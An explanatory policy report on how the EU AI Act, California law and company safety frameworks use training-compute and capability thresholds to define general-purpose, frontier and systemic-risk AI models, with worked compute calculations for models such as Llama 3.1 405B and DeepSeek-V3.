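# How laws and AI companies turn labels such as "general-purpose AI" and "frontier model" into thresholds

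## What a threshold is and how training compute is counted

AI laws and AI companies' own safety policies attach duties to categories of model. The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models" and sets stricter duties for those "with systemic risk". California law covers "frontier models", and OpenAI's safety policy covers models with "High capability" in a dangerous field such as biology. A developer whose model falls into one of these categories may have to test it for hazards, report serious incidents, publish a safety plan or protect the model from theft. A label alone doesn't determine which models it covers, so whoever writes the law or policy has to choose a quantity to measure and a value at which the duties begin.

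US banking law followed the same steps. Congress wanted closer supervision of banks labeled "systemically important", meaning that their collapse would hurt the whole economy. Nobody can measure the damage from a collapse that has not happened, so the law uses total assets as a proxy. The trigger is $250 billion, and the duty is to submit to heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives this example and defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

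In California, the label "frontier model" stands for unusual capability, the proxy is the amount of computation used in training, the trigger is 10^26 operations, and the duties are mostly to publish and report information. Each step can go wrong. Risk increases gradually but a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it. The proxy can also become a less accurate measure of what it stands for, in which case changing the number may not be enough and the rule-maker may need a different proxy.

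### Inputs, capabilities and company size

Rule-makers have mostly tied their triggers to what went into a model, what the model can do, or who made it.

An input trigger depends on how much computation or money a developer uses to train a model. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. Inputs are convenient because developers have to budget for compute, so they estimate it before training starts and know early which duties will apply.

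A capability trigger depends on how a finished model performs in tests, such as whether it gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use such triggers, as does a US executive order of June 2026, which relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities. These tests relate much more directly to the harms people worry about, but the results arrive after the developer has made most of the decisions about data and design. Bommasani and colleagues also consider it an open question which evaluations should be trusted.

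Other triggers concern the company: its revenue, usually, or its number of employees. They spare small firms. The same authors advise against general company measures of this sort, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can count as small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry that is merely trying out AI would fall inside the net. A revenue line makes more sense as an extra condition for developers whose models already exceed a compute line. (The authors also consider the number of users, which nobody knows until after release.)

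Lawmakers have mostly started from compute, even though capability looks like the better choice in principle. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain the appeal of imperfect proxies in practical terms, saying that they are often easier to administer and communicate, and that companies can predict the outcome. A common compromise is to use compute as an easy first filter to select models for closer examination. Bommasani and colleagues think compute thresholds work best that way, if governments use them at all, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, takes a similar position.

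### Presumptions, and who does the classifying

A compute threshold can be a fixed rule or a presumption. California uses a fixed rule, under which any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if it turns out to be mediocre. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides a procedure for contesting this classification. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the tier. This makes classification less predictable, but it provides a way to correct mistakes when compute, a crude proxy, wrongly includes or excludes a model.

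The developer usually classifies its own model first, because only the developer has the numbers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute rules in the EU and the US have relied on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues see a warning in an earlier AI rule in New York, which let firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which firms disclosed nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they had been required to.

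The alternatives to a company assessing itself are a regulator or an outside evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with deep access to confidential information, and they cite the poor record of self-assessment in other industries. Training compute, one of the two main proxies, is easy for a developer to calculate, but outsiders would have to monitor the computing facilities to confirm it. Capability tests, the other proxy, are harder to design, but an outsider with access to the model can rerun them.

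### Where the labels came from

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They used it for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks, such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before use. EU legislators later chose "general-purpose", and policy writers now often treat the two terms as equivalent.

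"Frontier AI" entered the regulatory debate two years later. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined it as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They left out narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules suit those better. They also conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a regulation, and suggested treating a very large amount of computation as an initial sign that a model might qualify.

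Leading AI companies adopted a different meaning in May 2024, when they signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that defined a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. This definition ranks models against each other, regardless of how dangerous they are or how much compute they used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues set the cutoff at a year behind the best models.

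The choice between these meanings matters over time. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, but by then it has probably dropped out of the frontier in the relative sense. Relative definitions also depend on the pace of progress. If the field stalled for a year, hardly any new model would beat those already in use, and the Forum's category would nearly empty out. A compute threshold stays at the same number until somebody amends it, even as new models exceed it.

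### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, however long it takes, while chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised the EU to write just "operations", which would also include arithmetic on whole numbers.

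For language models there is a well-known shortcut:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute. N is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data, counting a token again each time the model processes it.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the "forward pass", the model processes the token and makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The "backward pass" then calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The two passes therefore take 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

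Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an easy case, since the company published both numbers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is also the total Meta reports. The shortcut leaves out some operations, chiefly in the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, where the number of operations grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the shortcut with a more detailed calculation for the same model, which gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

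DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts": the model contains many sub-networks, and a routing step sends each token to a few of them. Llama 3.1 405B is "dense", meaning that every parameter works on every token. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so with the active parameters the sum is:

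6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times as much, and the EU's threshold lies between the two results. The smaller result is correct because the formula counts arithmetic operations, and a parameter in a sub-network that a token never reaches isn't used in any arithmetic for that token. Most of the 671 billion are used over the whole training run, but on different tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend counting active parameters for this reason, and model builders do the same. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model with 400 billion parameters at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP because only 13 billion are active. The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission restricts it to dense models.

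A second method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, each of which can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Even at peak speed throughout, the chips could have performed only about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, so a total of 6 × 10^25 was physically impossible.

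Both methods give estimates. Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. Errors of this size would not change which side of the EU line Llama 3.1 405B (nearly four times the line) or DeepSeek-V3 (a third of it) falls on, but they could for a model at 9 × 10^24, just below the line.

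### What goes into the total

The formula covers a single training run on a known amount of data. Developers do much more computing than that to produce a finished model, and a counting rule has to include or exclude each part of it.

Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first large run. The European Commission counts it toward training compute, along with anything else that directly updates the model's parameters. Post-training took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip hours, under 0.2 percent, so including it hardly changes the total. For DeepSeek's later reasoning model R1, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of around 20 percent. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than a fifth of the total, and R1's post-training is about at that limit.

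The two EU documents treat synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, differently. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it when the data could also be used to train other models. They argue that auditors can't easily tell which data is synthetic, and that a company that generates its own should not look bigger than one that buys it. The European Commission counts this compute unless the data is publicly accessible, so a developer could lower its official total by publishing the dataset. The Commission also counts rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 and keeps 10, all 100 go into the total. Generation can add a lot to that total. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, about 2N, but at that rejection rate each token kept takes 20N to produce, compared with 6N to train on it once, assuming the generating model is the same size.

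They agree on excluding discarded runs, such as failed experiments and exploratory research, because these improve the model only through what people learned from them. DeepSeek's total chip hours likewise exclude its earlier research and test runs, so the total is less than the computing used to develop the model.

Developers can also build models from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The European Commission does not count the teacher's training, so the computation used to train R1 adds nothing to DeepSeek-V3's total, even though DeepSeek distilled some of R1's reasoning ability into V3. The Commission does count earlier training when a developer merges the parameters of several models or starts a new model from existing parameters. Erben and colleagues discuss a hard case in which a developer combines ten models, each trained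 with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They would by default count only the largest model, though they admit that a developer could hide computation this way. Their total would be 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed the EU threshold, while the Commission's wording would include all ten models, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

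## The EU's "general-purpose AI model"

"General-purpose AI model" is the wider of the AI Act's two tiers. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must write technical documentation for regulators, tell businesses that build on the model what its abilities and limits are, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model is also in the upper, systemic-risk tier.

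### What Article 3(63) requires

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other developers must be able to build it into a variety of products. The method of release doesn't matter, so a free download can qualify as well as a paid service. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

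The article also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns by predicting the next word of a text. The phrase begins with "including where", so this kind of training is typical but not required.

None of this gives developers a numerical threshold. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, comes closest. Under it, a model should count as general and competent at many tasks if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The recital doesn't specify how much data is "large".

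### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

The European Commission tried to make the definition testable in its July 2025 guidelines. It thought a list of required tasks would be unworkable because these models have too many uses. In April 2025, the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, had released a draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which called benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably. The Commission also wanted something easy to check because many small companies would have to apply the test.

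Under the EU's criteria, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (including speech and computer code) or images or video from text.

Compute suits recital 98 because one figure covers both parameters and data. The 6ND shortcut shows how much data the criterion implies for a model with exactly a billion parameters:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

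That is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A model with ten billion parameters would reach the threshold with a tenth as many.

A developer can use fewer parameters and more training data, or the reverse, so the compute criterion and the recital's parameter figure sometimes give different results. The Commission based its compute threshold on eight widely used models, which it describes without naming. One has 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's one billion, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which brings it to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and over the threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

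The Commission chose language as a qualifying output because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives a model so wide a range of abilities. Image and video generators usually do less, but the Commission included those that generate from text because they can produce such varied content.

For this tier, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters, so generating synthetic data does not count toward the 10^23 threshold.

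### Why the number rose tenfold

The AI Office had proposed 10^22 FLOP in April. It based that figure on four models with roughly one to a few billion parameters. Three were language models, trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the fourth was an image generator trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

For the final text, the Commission dropped the two smallest language models and added six others, all above 10^23. It said the two dropped models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them only for research. This is a reasonable argument for a law about products on the market, but the new sample also reflects that companies now train small models on more data. The larger of the two dropped models was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while the Commission lists between 10 and 36 trillion for five of the six additions.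 If companies keep adding data, a typical billion-parameter model will end up well above 10^23. The Commission says it may change its approach as the technology evolves.

The April draft also presumed, unless evidence showed otherwise, that a text or image model above 10^22 was general-purpose and that one below it was not. The final guidelines call the threshold an "indicative criterion", which is weaker than a presumption.

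The draft guidelines gave the example of a model trained only on code, with 10^23 FLOP, that might not count as general-purpose because coding was "a narrow set of tasks". The final guidelines omit this example, and a footnote confirms that code counts as text. A large coding model therefore meets the criterion, and its developer has no official example to cite when arguing that the model is not general-purpose.

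### An indicative test

The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk is in Article 51 of the Act, and a developer above it must notify the Commission even if it plans to contest the classification. Developers at the lower tier do not have to notify the Commission and instead assess themselves against the guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act's duties for general-purpose models and has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores the 10^23 figure risks enforcement action.

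The definition also takes precedence over the criterion when the two conflict. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks generality or can't do a wide range of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is general-purpose if it has those qualities. The European Commission repeats in its FAQ that the compute threshold is "not an absolute rule". It was less careful in an announcement from the day before the duties began, reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, which defines these models as ones trained with over 10^23 FLOP and capable of generating language.

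The Commission gives the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The model meets both halves of the criterion because it exceeds the threshold and its output is text. The developer must still check what the model can do against the definition in Article 3(63). If it can only turn speech into text, its range of tasks is too narrow for it to be a general-purpose AI model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

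The guidelines apply the same reasoning to other models. The table assumes that each specialised model does only the task it was built for.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
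| Reading text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music with sung lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Raising image resolution | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather modelling | 10^24 | No | No |

The image-resolution case is odd because the criterion covers images generated from text, and a model that sharpens an existing picture doesn't need text. The Commission still counts the model as meeting the criterion because it generates images, which was the wording of the April draft. The final answer is the same whether or not the model meets the criterion.

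All the exceptions in these examples exclude a model from the label. The Commission gives no example of a model below 10^23 FLOP that qualifies because it is unusually capable. It also doesn't say what evidence would show this, though it may take benchmarks into account in future. Distillation could plausibly produce such a model, since the compute used to train the teacher model does not count toward the student's total.

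### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading a model to someone else's repository doesn't shift the duties to the host. A company becomes the provider of a model it didn't train if the original developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and the company builds the model into a product and sells it there.

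More commonly, a business fine-tunes an existing model on its own data, and the AI Act does not specify when this makes the business a provider. The European Commission starts from EU product law, under which a product may count as new if someone has overhauled it to change its performance or purpose. A business that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicative criterion, which a modification meets if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

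Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to cross the one-third threshold. If the modifier trains all the parameters, the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The threshold is then a third of the original amount of training data, which is 5.2 trillion tokens for this model.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The AI Office's April draft had set fixed thresholds of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for those with systemic risk.

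Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for the original model's tier:

Systemic-risk model: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Other general-purpose model: 10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

These fallback figures are usually stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute, because most models in a tier used more compute than the tier's minimum. Suppose a company trains Llama 3.1 405B on another 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta published the model's training compute, and the company used far less than a third of it, so the company is not a provider. If Meta had kept the figure secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the same work would have exceeded the fallback, and the company would have taken on the duties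 of a provider of a systemic-risk model. The gap is wider for DeepSeek-V3, where a third of the known total is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33 times the fallback figure for its tier.

A company that becomes a provider in the lower tier by modifying a model has fairly light duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the upper tier's duties.

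The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, so the developer's later fine-tuning does not create a new model.

### Can a smaller modification matter?

The legal question is whether a model has changed significantly, but compute measures only how much training the modifier did. A short training run to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests would use very little compute but could increase the risk considerably.

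DeepSeek's R1 is a harder case for the rule. DeepSeek built it by training V3 to reason at length before answering. Erben and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 20 percent of V3's training compute for this work, which is below the one-third threshold. If a different company had done it, that company would not have become a provider based on compute alone, even though it had turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

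The Commission defends the threshold partly by saying that it does not want every business that adapts a model to take on a developer's duties. Its FAQ says the threshold is deliberately high so that the vast majority can build on existing models freely. The Commission also argues that a modification above the one-third threshold will probably have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on systemic risk. It concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold now and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". In April the AI Office had gone further and assumed that no modification by an outside company yet changed systemic risk significantly.

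These are good reasons to treat modifications above a third as significant, but they don't show that smaller ones are insignificant. Under the guidelines, a smaller modification could still count, since the criterion is indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The European Commission's FAQ makes that harder to argue, because it says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

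The final version also dropped a safeguard from the April draft. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and another company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. The draft would have presumed the second company to be the provider of a systemic-risk model if it knew or should have known the original figure, because nobody had yet assessed the model for systemic risk. Under the final criterion, the second company is not a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company's model remains below the threshold, so on compute alone neither company has to carry out the assessment.

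### Changes and first enforcement in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postpones many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but does not change this definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 3(63). As of May 2026, the European Commission listed no revised version of its guidelines.

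The AI Office already had sole authority over applications built on a general-purpose model when the same company had developed both. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended this authority to cases where the developers belong to the same corporate group, with some exceptions. The label can therefore also determine whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the products built on a model.

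The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had not published summaries of their training content, as providers must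 for every general-purpose model. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A request does not settle whether the recipient's model is general-purpose, and a company that disputes the label could still argue before the Court of Justice that 10^23 is the wrong test.

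## The EU's "systemic risk" category

The AI Act's upper tier adds safety duties to the lower tier's documentation duties. A company with a model in this tier must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The company must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

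Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products other companies build on the models. Nobody could apply this definition directly to a model still in training, so the Act classifies models by their capabilities and uses training compute as a proxy for those capabilities.

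### What Article 51 tests

Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The article calls for evaluating a model's capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks.

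The compute threshold appears only in the article's second paragraph, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A model is therefore placed in the tier because of its capabilities, with compute serving as evidence of them.

A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP legally belongs in the systemic-risk category if it matches the best models in the world, but the European Commission has not yet specified benchmarks for that comparison. Until it does, its guidelines say a developer must notify it only if a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or was made by modifying another company's systemic-risk model enough to meet the one-third rule. The developer of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP model would therefore not have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model and designate it.

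The capability test and the compute test also diverge over time. The Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. A growing number of models can therefore exceed the threshold without being near the frontier, and the Act leaves it to their developers to point this out.

### Notification, often before training

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers usually learn this before the model meets the test, because the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have to notify the Commission then.

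The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep watching the total for as long as it works on the model. Suppose it plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides on a round of reinforcement learning that takes a fifth as much again:

9 × 10^24 × 1.2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

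The extra training moves the model into the upper tier, and the two weeks begin once the developer can foresee this.

Notice given before training has limited value for judging risk, because there is no model to test yet. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues suggested a first notification once the developer has decided how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training. The developer would send more detail when training ends, and again when the model is final.

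### How a developer can contest the label

A developer can argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The developer has the burden of proof, and the European Commission will consider whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture and training data. It will also consider how far the model is above the threshold, so the developer of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a better case than the developer of one at 5 × 10^26.

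A developer can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission has narrowed this option by ruling out arguments based on safeguards. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, for example, counts towards a company's duty to reduce risk but does not release the company from that duty. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

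The upper tier's duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

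Article 52 sets out no procedure for removing a model from the category if it was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification", and the reassessment procedure in Article 52 covers only models that the Commission has designated. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, was close to the best models when Meta released it in July 2024. In late 2026, the developer of a new model with the same compute and abilities would have a good case that it is not among the most advanced. Raising the threshold would be the simplest way to remove older models from the category.

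### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model in the tier itself, whatever its training compute, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the types of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
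- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives no weights or passing scores, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. This lets the Commission deal with a model that is highly capable for its compute, for example because its developer distilled it from a larger one.

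Under the criteria about users, a model can be designated for its impact even if more capable models exist. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), another study for the research centre, proposes a way to measure reach. Its example is a model's biases, which become a systemic risk when the model is widely used. Training compute does not measure how many people use a model, so changing the compute threshold would not help with such cases.

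The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific advisory panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, and only for reasons that have arisen since. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give the required notification. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the test, and the Commission can fine the developer.

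| | High-impact capabilities | Designation under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The developer, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the panel |
| Main evidence | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Capabilities, users and the other listed criteria |
| When duties begin | When the model meets the test | When the Commission informs the developer |
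| How to contest | Arguments sent with the notification | Request for reassessment after six months |

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers in the upper tier to assess and reduce systemic risks but says little about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, fills in the method. Outside experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it. A company can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that does not sign has to show that its own approach is adequate. Most leading Western AI companies signed, with Meta the notable exception, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

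The Code's safety and security chapter adds capability thresholds to a category defined by compute. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company sets its own "systemic risk tiers", which it must define by measurable model capabilities. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. A company might set one biological tier at the ability to give a novice substantial help with a known pathogen, and a higher tier at the ability to help an expert design a new pathogen. The company must then say which safeguards it expects to need at each tier and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead.

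Two models with the same training compute therefore have the same legal label but can need very different safeguards. The companies' own safety frameworks already worked in much the same way, which makes the Code easier for them to adopt. The Code does not set common tiers, so two signatories can set theirs at different levels. Signatories send their frameworks and their reports on each model to the AI Office, which can question a lax tier.

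The Code has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, and the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for measurement error. The developer must also have no reason to expect that the new model could cause harm in new ways or that a design change adds risk. Mainly, the провision exempts the developer from arranging evaluation by independent outsiders, which the Code otherwise normally requires. This helps a company that releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. The model stays in the systemic-risk category, so the provision only partly offsets a compute threshold that includes models behind the frontier.

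The four risks are also narrower than the Act's definition, which mentions fundamental rights. The Code asks signatories to look for other systemic risks too, but some observers expect regulators to concentrate on the most dramatic ones. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not devote its enforcement resources only to cyberattacks and loss of control.

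### Where 10^25 came from

The AI Act was originally meant to cover only applications of AI. After ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, legislators decided to regulate the underlying models as well. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models, which would have left little use for a compute threshold. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the Act that December, including a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

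Recital 111 explains why compute is used but not why the threshold is 10^25. It calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability at the time and describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. Erben and colleagues infer that legislators probably wanted to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. This fits the Commission's statement after the deal, which named OpenAI's GPT-4, and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, as the models above the threshold. On that reading, 10^25 was chosen to capture the most advanced models of late 2023, not to estimate the compute at which models become dangerous.

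### Keeping, raising or replacing the number

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had outside experts study how to apply these rules. The six resulting reports do not represent the Commission's position. In one of them, Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the number California uses. They thought the lower threshold would cover too many models, including earlier-generation ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office could not examine them all properly. They also thought a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

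Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. Algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, and a regulator that wants to cover every model able to do some dangerous thing would have to keep lowering the threshold. If the aim is to study the newest capabilities as they first appear, the threshold would have to rise as the largest training runs grow. Erben and colleagues favour this second aim, and the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities supports them. For capable models trained with less compute, they would rely mainly on other means, including designation.

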